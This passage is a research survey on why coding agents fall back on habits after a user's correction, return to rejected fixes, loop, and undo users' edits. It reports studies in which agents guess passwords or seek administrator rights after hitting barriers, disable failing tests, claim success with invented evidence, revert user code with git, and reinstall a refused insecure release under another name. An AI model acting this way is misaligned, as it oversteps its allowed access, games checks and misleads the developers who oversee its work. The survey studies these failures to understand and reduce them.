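A correction leaves the habit in place. Each time the agent writes an install command, the model weighs the habit against the correction again.

A simplified calculation shows how a habit from training and a correction interact. Suppose the model would choose npm over pnpm 95% of the time without any instruction, which is odds of 19 to 1, and the developer's correction multiplies the odds of pnpm by 1,000. The odds are then 1,000 to 19 in favour of pnpm, so the model still chooses npm about 1.9% of the time. If the model had started with no preference, it would choose npm about 0.1% of the time after the same correction.

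A failure rate of 1.9% sounds harmless, but the agent may install many packages. If p is the chance of using npm on any one install and n is the number of installs, then:

P(at least one repeat) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1.9%, the chance of at least one repeat is about 17% over ten installs and 53% over forty. If p is 0.1%, the chance over forty is about 4%. The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any rule that comes up often, such as one about code comments, which may apply hundreds of times in one session. AI Hero comments that a pnpm instruction in CLAUDE.md "works most of the time", which would still make a repeat quite possible in a long session.

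The formula assumes that installs are independent, which is probably wrong. If agents imitate their own earlier commands, repeats would cluster in some sessions and be absent from others.

An agent can go back to a habit even when the correction was an error from the computer. *You Name It, I Run It* (2024) describes an agent that installs software projects and runs their tests. It often used sudo, which runs a command with administrator rights, on machines that did not have it. After the error, the agent fixed the command but used sudo again in later ones. The agent is old, but its behaviour closely resembles the pnpm case, because each fix covered only the command that had just failed.

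Models also differ in their habits. In a Cursor forum post, *Sonnet 3.7 Agent runs new dev servers*, a user complained that Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept starting new development servers (programs that show a website while someone works on it), even though the user had forbidden this in both the rules and the chat. Google's Gemini 2.5 did not do it. This is one person's report about an older model, but it suggests why a rule that works with one model may stop working when the user switches to another.

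### A habit measured in real sessions

Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* has some of the best figures on how often a habit overrides a written instruction. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, has a shell tool that runs commands from the project's top folder unless the model names another folder in a separate setting called `cwd`. Agents sometimes wrote commands like `cd src && npm test` instead, which is the usual way to run something in another folder, and the tool rejected all of these commands.

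Shell commands that used `cd` instead of the tool's `cwd` option made up 3.46% of all shell calls and affected 18% of sessions. Agents took 2.7 turns on average to recover, and some never fully recovered within the session. According to Kiro, models fell back on `cd` because they had seen the pattern millions of times in training, even though the tool's description offered `cwd`.

The two percentages also suggest that the errors were not spread evenly across sessions. If errors were independent and every session had the same number of shell calls, six calls per session would be enough for about 19% of sessions to contain an error, and forty calls would raise that to 76%. Kiro doesn't report how many calls a session contains, but if many contain dozens, most of the errors must fall in a minority of sessions.

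When the model writes a command that breaks the restriction, Kiro now rewrites it into a form that the tool accepts, runs it, and adds a reminder of the correct form. Kiro's developers chose this over stating the restriction more forcefully. They expect it to bring the share of affected sessions close to zero, but they have not published a measured result.

In Kiro, a written instruction was enough to override one habit. Agents searched for Python files with the pattern `*.py`, which covers all subfolders in ripgrep, a popular search tool. Kiro requires `**/*.py` instead, so the searches found nothing. They also gave no error, so the agents assumed that the files didn't exist. After Kiro added one line to the tool's description, the share of searches with the wrong pattern fell from 26.10% to 0.30%.

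The difference is probably that the search description had not mentioned the unusual pattern before, so the model had only its habit to go on. The 3.46% remained even though the model already had a description of `cwd`. How often agents would have used `cd` without that description is unknown. Both cases concern a tool's instructions rather than a user's correction, and the figures are the company's own. Still, they show that telling a model something once can remove nearly all of a habit and leave enough to affect many sessions.

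### Old knowledge about code libraries

Researchers have studied knowledge conflict in code mainly through changes to libraries, collections of ready-made functions that programmers call from their own code. A library's API consists of the names of these functions and the inputs they accept. When maintainers change an API, models trained before the change have learned the old version.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to eight Python libraries. The maintainers had withdrawn and replaced 45 functions, modified 128 and added 97, all after December 2023, when the models' training data ended. The researchers gave each model a short note describing the change, with or without the full documentation, and asked for a working example.

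The adoption rate is the share of answers that made at least some use of the change, as judged by GPT-5 mini. The executable rate is the share of those answers that ran without an error. With only the short note, the models averaged 74.64% on adoption and 42.55% on execution. When they also had the documentation, they averaged 92.87% and 66.36%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only about 32% of all answers both adopted the change and ran with just the note, compared with about 62% with the documentation added.

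Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code, including for withdrawn functions and made-up inputs, also helped. The executable rate rose by 11.33% in relative terms, to about 73.9%, and most of the gain came from the check.

Modified functions were the hardest, with an executable rate of 58.19% even with documentation. The researchers think this is because the function keeps its name while its inputs change, so a model can easily write the old call. A user's correction can run into the same problem. If a developer tells an agent to keep using a familiar command but change one option, the agent may well get the command right and the option wrong.

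But old habits probably caused only a minority of the failures. With documentation, reasoning and self-checking, only 195 of the 2,970 answers still did not apply the change. Of these, 16.4% used only the old function and 42.1% left out something the update required, which could also mean calling the function in the old way. These two groups make up just under 4% of all answers. Old habits may also explain some of the 781 answers that applied the change but failed to run, though many of those had ordinary errors such as the wrong type of input. The 97 new functions had no old version to conflict with.

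The test also used old models, including CodeLlama (2023) and GPT-4o mini (2024). Newer models would probably do much better, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with models from 2026.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of recent models. It tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models on 29 versions of three Python libraries. In one task, models filled in a missing function call in real code. A description of the function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but adding a line that named the required library version made no measurable difference. Even GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on those that had stayed the same.

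The version line may have had a small benefit that the average didn't show, because about five in six of the functions in that task had never changed. The models also worked without tools or extended reasoning, whereas an agent could have looked up the installed version. Cipollone and colleagues reply that an agent writes hundreds of calls in one pass and looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. If the old call still runs, the agent gets no error message that would reveal the gap.

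These results suggest that a correction should say exactly what to do. "Use pnpm, not npm" names both the wrong command and the right one, whereas "Follow the conventions of this version" leaves the model to work out what has changed, using the same out-of-date knowledge that caused the mistake. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) recommends runnable examples and explicit descriptions of a function's inputs for similar reasons. It also tracked another failure, in which a model writes the functionality itself instead of calling the new function it was given.

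### The habit of finishing the task

Training also teaches agents to finish what they start, which can work against a correction. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied open-source projects with written rules for AI-generated code. Some require contributors to run certain checks or disclose that they used AI. Others reserve certain steps for a human or ban AI contributions altogether.

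The researchers took 106 reported problems from 49 such projects and asked four agents to fix them. On their own, the agents opened the file containing the rules in only 12 of 347 runs, and none of them refused to work on a project that banned AI contributions.

Quoting the relevant rule in AGENTS.md had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its use of AI in 77% of runs with the quotation and 37% without it. But quoting the rule about running checks made little difference. GPT-5.3-Codex ran them in 8% of runs with the quotation and 4% without it, while GPT-5.5 ran them in 92% either way. Each model seemed to run checks about as often as it normally did, regardless of what was in the file.

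When an agent broke a rule, the researchers sent it one message in the same session, naming the rule and asking it to fix its submission. This part of the experiment comes closest to a user's correction. The table shows how many of the runs that received this message then complied.

| Agent and model | Ran the required checks | Disclosed the use of AI | Withdrew a banned contribution | Left a reserved step to a human |
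|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 of 14 | 17 of 23 | 4 of 27 | 3 of 9 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-Codex | 27 of 27 | 11 of 25 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 9 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 2 of 2 | 18 of 19 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 of 19 | 18 of 19 | 7 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5.3-Codex went from almost never running the checks to always running them, so a direct message can override a habit that a standing rule barely affects. But the experiment ended after one message, so it doesn't show whether the model would have run the checks on its next task. The same model scored low on disclosure partly because it often named the wrong company as its maker, which is a different kind of error.

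Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist instructions that undo it. They suggest this happens because training never rewards an agent for stopping. This is plausible, because developers often score coding agents on whether their code passes tests, and an agent that declines to write code can't pass them. But they didn't vary the training, so they couldn't test this explanation.

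Their conclusion is also too broad for what they tested. They only asked agents to undo work by withdrawing the whole contribution, which meant abandoning the user's task. The agents may have given the user's request more weight than the project's rules. A developer who says "revert that change" is the person who set the task, so the agent has much less reason to resist.

The researchers also argue that more capable models are harder to stop because they are better at finishing the task, but the evidence for this is thin. GPT-5.5 withdrew in none of its 30 cases and GPT-5.3-Codex in two of 30, a difference far too small to show that their true rates differ. The researchers note that zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11.6%. The results do show that the stronger model was no better at withdrawing in these cases.

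This suggests that an agent will follow a user's correction less reliably when doing so gets in the way of the task. Using pnpm doesn't get in the way, since either tool can install the calendar. If the developer had instead said "don't add any new packages", the agent would have to write the calendar itself or report that it couldn't do the job, and its habit of finishing tasks would make it more likely to install something. Okamoto and colleagues' experiment with the purchasing assistant is consistent with this, because urgency made the models much less likely to follow the regulation.

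### Obeying a wrong instruction

Models can also obey too readily, so training them to obey more is not a full solution. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) asked five models to fix 538 short Python programs, each with a bug. In one condition, an instruction correctly identified the cause of the bug. In another, the instruction confidently blamed an unrelated part of the program. The researchers then tested whether each corrected program worked.

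| Model | Programs fixed with a correct diagnosis | Programs fixed with a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

These percentages come from the counts Jaiswal and colleagues report for each model. In one example, a program failed because of a misspelled function name. The instruction attributed the failure to the code for turning right, and the model rewrote that code without fixing the misspelling.

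When the researchers separately asked the models whether the wrong instructions pointed to the real cause, the models mostly said no. This resembles Kruthof's finding that models could state a constraint and still break it. But asking whether an instruction is right invites the model to doubt it, unlike asking it to fix the program.

The gap between the two columns overstates how often the models followed the wrong diagnosis, because a model that ignored the diagnosis and searched for the bug on its own without finding it would also count as a failure in the second column. The evidence of harm is clearest for the three open-weight models (Kimi, GLM and Qwen), which fixed fewer programs with a wrong diagnosis than with none.

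When the first wrong instruction had made a program fail more tests, the researchers then gave the model up to five more wrong instructions, each with a failing test. Models were no more likely to escape in the later rounds than in the first. When the models were then allowed to repair the damaged programs without any instruction, most of the programs still failed after five attempts. The researchers call this damage irrecoverable, but a developer could go back to an earlier version of the program. The models also worked on single functions with little or no extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to an agent that can explore a project.

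The two studies are more consistent than they first appear, because in both experiments the models mostly did what produced a finished piece of code. Acting on a wrong diagnosis meant changing some code, while obeying a ban on AI contributions meant delivering nothing. This explanation is an inference from two quite different experiments. The source of the instruction may also matter, since the wrong diagnosis came as a direct request and the ban came from the project's rules.

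### Preferences and factual claims

How far an agent should defer depends partly on whether the user is stating a preference or making a claim. "Use pnpm" is a preference. No test can show that it is wrong, and the developer has the right to settle it, so the agent should follow it without being reminded, although it may have reason to warn about a package that pnpm can't install. "The bug is in the login code" is a claim, and the agent should test it by running the program before changing much code.

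Many corrections contain both a rule and a diagnosis. If a developer says "stop changing the cache settings, they aren't the problem", a sensible agent would leave the settings alone, but it would also report any evidence that they are the cause, since the diagnosis may be mistaken.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* suggests that a small amount of text can change whether agents follow an outdated instruction file or the existing code. With an outdated file, the agents' choices matched the code only about 4% of the time, but one added sentence raised this to 91.4%. Claude Code went from 7.5% to 94.4%, and Codex CLI went from near zero to 88.3%.

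The same approach could backfire after a correction, because the existing code often contains what the user wants to change. In the pnpm session, an old build script might still call npm. An agent that trusts the code over the instructions could take the script as evidence for npm, which it already favours from training. The developer can reduce this risk by saying which tool is current, for example "we have moved to pnpm, and the old build script is out of date".

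## Why does an agent return to an approach that was rejected or has failed?

A user can reject a whole approach as well as a single command. In the library example, the developer ruled out resolving a version conflict by downgrading a package to an old release with a security hole, but the agent did it anyway after two other fixes failed.

Here the developer rejected one fix, and the other two failed in the environment (the computer, its tools and the tests). If the agent repeats a fix that failed in the environment, it will usually get the same error. But the old release, which the developer rejected, installs without trouble and passes the tests, because a security hole doesn't cause an error. The developer's message is the agent's only evidence that it shouldn't use that release.

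Nearly all the experiments on repeated approaches study rejection by the environment, such as an error message, rather than by a user. They test whether a model changes course when its context contains evidence against its plan, which it also has to do after a user rejects an approach. They don't test how much weight a model gives a user's word when the rejected approach would work. A user's plain-language rejection may also be easier to interpret than an error message. The rates in these experiments therefore don't estimate how often agents use an approach after a user has rejected it.

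### How a refused fix comes back

The agent concludes that one package is too new for the other, so going back to the old release seems the obvious fix. The developer rejects that fix, but the agent keeps its diagnosis. It tries the two next best fixes, and when both fail, the old release looks best again.

An agent may return to a rejected approach under a new description. For example, after a developer rejects a command that would install a release with a security hole on a website, the agent might add an "override", a setting that forces the package manager to install a particular version, and call this resolving a version conflict. The website gets the same release, but neither the command nor the wording matches what the developer refused.

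Invented numbers illustrate how strong this pull can be. Suppose the model would choose the old release 60% of the time, an upgrade of the other package 25% of the time, and two copies of the library side by side 15% of the time. The developer refuses the old release, but the agent's context doesn't include the refusal or the reason, perhaps because a summary left them out. The errors from failed fixes stay in the context, and the agent doesn't retry those fixes. Its relative preferences among the remaining options don't change.

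| What has happened since the refusal | Chance that the agent proposes the old release next |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% |
| Two copies side by side have failed | 71% |
| The upgrade has failed | 80% |
| Both have failed | 100% |

If the agent lost the record of its failures too, the chance would be 60% on every attempt, or about 94% over three attempts.

Suppose the refusal is in the context and cuts the weight of the old release from 60 to 3. The agent also has a fourth option, telling the developer that it has found no acceptable fix, with a weight of 2. The chance that it proposes the old release next is about 7%. After the other two fixes have failed, only the old release and the fourth option remain, so the chance rises to 60% (3 out of 5). How often the refused fix returns then depends on how likely the agent is to stop and ask. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested rarely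 gave up a task, even after a direct message.

The reason for a refusal also matters. An agent told only not to downgrade the package might still use an override to install the old release, but knowing that the release has a security hole would give it a reason to avoid both. Agents can also lose their own reasons for avoiding an approach, as happened when a Claude Code bug deleted old reasoning.

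*Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) measured a similar problem in automated optimisation loops, where a model improves a system by picking edits from a catalogue. The model proposed an edit that was already in use or had been rejected in an earlier round 51% of the time with no history and 30% of the time when it could see the history. When a list identified these edits as already in use or rejected, the rate fell to 9%. Repeating the same list without explaining it made little difference. Adding an instruction not to propose any of them lowered the rate to 3%, but this further drop fell just short of statistical significance.

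So a model may propose a rejected option again even when the history is in its context, and stating that the option was rejected makes this much less likely. With the status stated, Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL-32B picked rejected edits less often than a random choice would have, but Mistral did not. The models presumably had other edits to choose from, so the 3% may not hold for an agent whose alternatives have all failed.

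Asking the agent to reconsider may not break the cycle either. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent judges an earlier choice by the same premises that led to it, so it can accept that choice again. In the library example, the agent would check whether the old release resolves the conflict and find that it does.

### How common loops are

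The simplest form of returning to a failed approach is a loop. *Wink* defines an infinite loop as a cycle of repetitive actions or reasoning in which the agent makes little or no progress. The cycle doesn't have to continue forever to count. The agent may repeat a tool call, keep failing to fix errors it introduced, or edit endlessly to resolve a merge conflict (a clash between two sets of changes to the same code). The team at Meta treated three similar calls in a row, repeated edits to one file, and long reasoning that leads nowhere as signs of a loop.

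The team's classifier found loops in 2,232 of about 42,800 records of ordinary use (5.21%), about a third of the rate for failing to follow instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 looped more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.59% against 2.18%), although it followed instructions better. Both rates are below the overall rate, so other models in the sample probably looped more. The team required its classifiers to be right in at least 80% of the cases they flagged, so up to a fifth of these loops may be false alarms. It didn't report how many loops the classifier missed.

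Probably few of these loops repeat a mistake the user has corrected, because an agent can loop without any message from the user. The classifier may also miss slower cycles, such as the one in the library example, where the agent tries an upgrade, then two copies, then the old release, and never makes three similar calls in a row.

*DeLoop* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a loop, in which the agent repeats a tool call with identical arguments and gets the same result, so the step adds no information. In its example, an agent counting clusters of servers on a grid asks for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it received, and gets the same coordinates each time. Rerunning a test after changing the code is not a loop if the output is new. The definition is easy to apply automatically, but it excludes the agent's return to the old release, which was refused the first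 time and installed successfully the second.

### What agents do after a decisive error

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between an agent's first serious error and the end of its run. They collected 1,794 runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. The runs covered 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks scored only on the final result, and 1,184 of the runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the failed runs, and two people checked each one against the full record.

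The researchers marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and passed the second point by about step 12. The first visible sign came at around step 16.

Among successful runs, 92% responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Successful and failed runs received error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), so the 92% must be a share of the runs that received one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on acting on an error than on seeing it.

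The timing of the signals probably explains part of the gap. In a typical failed run, the first visible signal came about four steps after recovery had become "impossible", so some of these agents may have had nothing to respond to in time. "Impossible" is a judgment in hindsight and means only that the agent did not recover afterwards.

Only 18% of the failed runs stopped soon after the point of no return. The table shows what the agents mainly did with the rest of the run. Wasted steps are those after that point.

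| Main behaviour after the point of no return | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Kept repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with invented evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

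Runs in which the agent repaired the wrong problem or repeated the same approach account for 39% of the failed runs but 68% of the wasted steps. Repairing the wrong problem is more relevant here, because the agent may try a different fix each time without changing its diagnosis.

In one case, an agent that had to create a shared folder ran the administrator command sudo and got the message that sudo was not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission. It then tried other folders but kept using sudo, and three more commands failed with the same message. It finally created the folder in the wrong place, inside the administrator's home folder, so it probably had the necessary rights from the start. False assumptions like this one were the most common cause of decisive errors, at 30.7%.

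Trying again can be reasonable, since the agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. The models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may recover more often.

### Enough evidence, but no change of course

More recent models have a similar problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 102 bug-fixing tasks. The researchers damaged the environment in one of twelve ways, for example by making the source code read-only. Some faults cleared when the agent retried, but six could be fixed only with outside help.

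For each fault, the researchers defined in advance what an agent must have observed, beyond a single error, to know what the problem was. If the source code was write-protected, for instance, the agent had to have an edit refused and then either check who owned the file or have a change to its permissions refused. A program found the step at which each run met this standard and counted what the agent did afterwards.

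Across the six barriers, agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, on average by about step 7.5. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average. Only 20.3% of runs ended within ten steps of the agent collecting enough evidence, and 34.0% continued until they hit a limit, normally the budget of 80 steps. The agents were allowed to end a task honestly by marking the result as unverified.

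By step 5 of one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had seen that its edit was refused, that the administrator account owned the folder, and that it could not change the permissions. It retried the edit, tried to gain administrator rights, edited a throwaway copy of the code, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when its budget ran out. All of these attempts followed from the belief that it could still finish the task alone. In the runs with these barriers, every request that the researchers classed as unsafe, such as guessing a password, came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

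Models differed widely in how long they continued. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never ran to the limit and made about 10 or 11 calls after the evidence was complete, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 ran to the limit in well over half of their runs. Chen and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, attribute the persistence to training that rewards finished tasks, but neither group varied the training.

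They also repeated the experiment with an extra tool for asking a human for help. The agents collected the evidence at the same point as before, but the average number of later calls fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and the share of runs that hit a limit fell to 6.7%. The agents evidently hadn't lacked information about the barrier. The tool made stopping more attractive, like giving more weight to the fourth option in the invented example. It came with instructions on when to use it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions. With the tool, agents in ten runs gave up on temporary faults that would have cleared after two failed calls.

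In ordinary use, the closest match to these barriers is a user declining the harness's request for permission to run a command. The harness blocks the command, and the agent learns that it can't proceed that way. An agent that looks for a way around a read-only folder may well look for another way to do what the user declined. But a refusal typed into the chat doesn't block anything, so the agent could carry out the refused fix on its first try and finish the task. A count of wasted calls wouldn't show a problem.

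### The same mistake in separate attempts

When an agent repeats a failed approach within a session, it may have lost the record of the failure, or its preference for that approach may have outweighed the record. Comparing separate attempts at the same task helps distinguish these causes, because each attempt starts with no memory of the others.

In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the model GLM-5.1 make five independent attempts at each of 300 reported problems in software projects. On one problem, in a Rust project called schemars, all five attempts made the same one-line edit to a list of keywords, went back to reading code without ever testing the change, and failed. Because the attempts were independent, forgetting an earlier failure cannot explain the repetition. It must come from what the attempts shared, which was the model, the harness and the problem description. The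 most likely source is the model's preferences.

GLM-5.1 could do better. The researchers then collected five new attempts using software that had analysed the failed ones. In one, the agent again started reading after an untested edit, and the software had it propose eight possible next actions, including continuing to read and running the relevant tests. The software briefly tried both of these and continued from the one that ran the tests. This attempt and three of the other four solved the problem, although the agent never saw the earlier failures.

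On the problems that GLM-5.1 never solved, its failed attempts mostly changed the same files. The average overlap was 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the files were identical in 93 of 198 problems. This is weaker evidence of a shared mistake, because the bug may be in those files, and two attempts can change the same file in different ways. The model's choices also varied somewhat, since 51 of the 300 problems had both successful and failed attempts.

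*The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) found that a model's repeated attempts to repair its code quickly become less effective. It tested fresh starts with only the original problem, on the hypothesis that the model would then explore other solutions instead of reworking the failing one. Fresh attempts help, but by less each time, which limits what a user can expect from clearing the session. With GLM-5.1, one attempt per problem solved 58.4 of the 300 problems on average, a second added 13.1, and a fifth added only 3.4.

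Starting over after a user rejects an approach can make things worse, because the agent loses the record of the refusal but still prefers that approach. This happened to the developer who had to correct GitHub Copilot's choice of name again on each new attempt.

### Why a refusal is harder to detect than a loop

A harness can detect exact repetition without understanding the task. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* converts the name and arguments of each tool call into a short code and compares it with the codes of the last 20 calls. This catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. The developers added the check after agents kept making identical calls, such as trying to read a file that didn't exist. Their earlier safeguards counted any use of the same kind of tool and reacted much later. The new check would still miss a repeated command with one option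 changed, because that call would get a different code.

The software in *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares failures instead of commands. It takes the first line of each error and removes numbers, memory addresses and file paths, so two failures of the same kind match even if the agent changed the command in between. It also tracks "edit churn", which means at least four edits to one file or edits to at least three files. It can end an unusually long run if there is edit churn, at least six outputs contain errors, and at least a fifth of the failures repeat an earlier one.

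Repeated failures alone are a poor sign that an agent is stuck. In 60 coding tasks the researchers examined, the same failure recurred in 45 runs, including 36 of the 50 that succeeded. The software therefore usually asks a language model to review the agent's recent actions before it intervenes. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 had edited the same file 11 times in 18 turns without running a test. After receiving a message describing this pattern, it ran the tests and finished in 31 turns. Without the software, Opus 4.8 also solved the task, but it took 42 turns and edited the file 18 times.

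Users don't refuse in a standard form that a program could compare. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether a message pushes back on the agent's work, and tells it to consider what the agent had just done, not tone alone. Refusing a tool call counts as a rejection, and asking a question that casts doubt on one of the agent's choices counts as a correction. Only adding information that the agent couldn't have had doesn't count as pushback.

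*The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives examples of how such a model can go wrong. If the agent adds the "remember me" box a user asked for on a login page, and the user then wants automatic login instead, the user has changed their mind. If a user pastes an error message without comment, and the error came from running the agent's code, the user has rejected the work. In a session from *SWE-chat*, a user asked for an update to a README file, interrupted the agent when it started running installation commands, and then repeated the request word for word, so the repeated message contains no objection when read on its own.

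After the harness detects a refusal, it still has to determine how much the refusal covers and detect the same approach in another form. In the library example, a downgrade and an override may have almost no text in common, and neither causes an error. Both install the release with the security hole, but a harness could check for that release only if it had a record of why the developer refused it.

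## Does an agent undo fixes and edits that the user made?

Users also correct agents by editing the code themselves, or by accepting a fix and expecting it to stay. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, analysed the sessions in *SWE-chat* and found that 59.0% contained repository changes attributed to the user.

Only some of these changes are corrections. According to *SWE-chat*, users wrote all the committed code in 25.0% of sessions, while the agent helped in other ways, such as explaining code. In another 33.9%, the user and the agent each wrote some of it. The two groups total 58.9%, so Tan and colleagues probably counted both to get 59.0%. Even in the second group, the user may have been writing a separate feature rather than correcting the agent's code.

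*SWE-chat* also found that users left about 30% of agent-written code out of their commits. An agent that kept working could restore some of this code, but the paper measures what survives at the commit, when the agent may already have finished. No published study appears to report how often agents undo users' edits in real sessions.

### How a user's edit disappears

Suppose the website's calendar has a three-line settings file. The agent reads it, so the text enters its context. The developer then edits the file to make the week start on Monday, without mentioning it in the chat. Later, the developer asks the agent to hide weekends, and the agent rewrites the file.

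| When the agent read the file | After the user's edit | After the agent's rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| `weekStart = "sunday"` | `weekStart = "monday"` | `weekStart = "sunday"` |
| `timeZone = "UTC"` | `timeZone = "UTC"` | `timeZone = "UTC"` |
| `showWeekends = true` | `showWeekends = true` | `showWeekends = false` |

The agent did what the developer asked, but it copied the first line from its context, which still said Sunday. A calendar that starts on Sunday works, so nothing fails. The developer will find out by looking at the calendar or by reading the diff (the list of changed lines), which shows the reversal next to the change they asked for.

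If the agent had replaced only the third line, Monday would have stayed even though the agent didn't know about it. Rewriting a longer block is riskier because the block is more likely to include something the user has changed.

Rereading the file before writing would help, but the old version would stay in the context beside the new one. The experiments on interference described earlier suggest that a strong model will rarely confuse two versions of one line. Confusion is more likely if the file has changed many times.

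An agent can also remove the edit by restoring an older version of the file. For example, if its change to hide weekends breaks the page, it might run `git checkout` on the settings file to start again. Git, the version control system that most projects use, then restores the last version it saved. If the developer hasn't staged or committed the Monday edit, git has no copy of it. Tan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 typically removed users' edits this way, or with `git stash`, which sets uncommitted changes aside. The edits in their experiment were wrong, but these commands remove correct edits too.

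Finally, the agent may see the edit and take it for a mistake. If the user changed the start of the week to Monday but an old test still expects Sunday, the agent might change it back to make the test pass. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observed something similar among agents working on the same code for different people. Agents that could see the history of earlier edits overwrote and redid more work, and transcripts suggest that they took those edits for failed attempts at their own task. The earlier edits came from other agents, not from users, but an agent could misread a user's unexplained edit just as easily.

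### Undone work in real logs

Tang and colleagues list the two reversals mentioned earlier, a return to an old interface style and the deletion of something the developer wanted kept, as examples of context loss. Rewriting a file from an old copy would produce this kind of reversal, but so would a lost instruction or a habit from training, and the published descriptions don't show which was the cause.

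The study can't show how often agents undo edits made by hand, because it leaves out repairs developers made without complaint. Developers said they had reverted, patched or finished the work themselves in 5.52% (about 83) of the episodes with a visible resolution. The researchers consider this an underestimate, and they did not check whether an agent later undid any of those repairs.

### An experiment with wrong edits

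Tan and colleagues tested what an agent does when a user changes the code it is working on. They used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects with tests that check each fix.

To find the code that mattered, the researchers had three models attempt each task and looked for lines that the attempts had in common. A separate agent then wrote a small edit near those lines, changing seven lines on average. The edit had to look like the work of a confident developer who had misunderstood the problem. For 150 tasks, tests confirmed that the official repair worked alone but failed when combined with the edit. For 42 more, the official repair no longer applied cleanly after the edit. The researchers found no usable edit for the remaining eight, so the agents received only messages on those tasks.

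During a run, software inserted the edit when the agent read or changed the relevant code. It could insert the edit up to three times, so an edit the agent had removed could reappear. Each time, GPT-4o wrote a message in the user's voice asking the agent to keep the edit. The messages became firmer, and the third insisted that the agent stop reverting or rewriting the user's code.

Nine models attempted every task three times with the edits and three times without them. The table shows the share of tasks they solved.

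| Model | Without user edits | With wrong user edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The user's edits lowered scores by an average of 7.7 points. They could affect models that were otherwise about equally good very differently. For example, MiniMax M2.7 did slightly better than Qwen 3.7 Max without the edits but much worse with them. On two smaller sets of longer tasks, the average losses were 4.9 and 3.4 points.

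### What the agents did with the edits

The researchers examined ten runs per model, chosen so that about half had solved the task, and had GPT-5.5 label the agent's response to the last edit. The agent removed the edit, replaced it or worked against it in 64 of the 90 runs, and kept it or built on it in 25. GPT-5.5, as the agent, acted against the edit in nine of its ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 each did so in eight. These are not rates for ordinary runs, partly because the researchers balanced the sample by outcome.

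The labels had no category for asking the user, so an agent that questioned the edit without acting for or against it would have counted as uncommitted. Only one of the 90 runs was labeled uncommitted, so the agents almost always settled the conflict themselves. The simulated user wrote only when the software tried to insert an edit, so an agent that asked a question might not have gotten an answer. Agents may ask more often when a real person answers.

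The study doesn't report how often agents notice the edits either, but in one run Claude Opus 4.8 missed an edit that the user had announced. Opus treated the user's messages as a prompt injection, which is text planted to trick an agent into following someone else's instructions. It ignored them, found the faulty line from the bug report still in place, and fixed it. It never removed the user's code, which by then appeared three times in the file, and the task failed. Without the edits, Opus had solved the same task with five tool calls.

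In 526 runs, a model failed a task with the user's edits after solving it without them. The user's wrong code was still active at the end of 63.3% of these runs. The share was above 70% for both MiniMax models and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was 17.2% for Opus 4.8, which most often failed by replacing the user's code with other wrong code.

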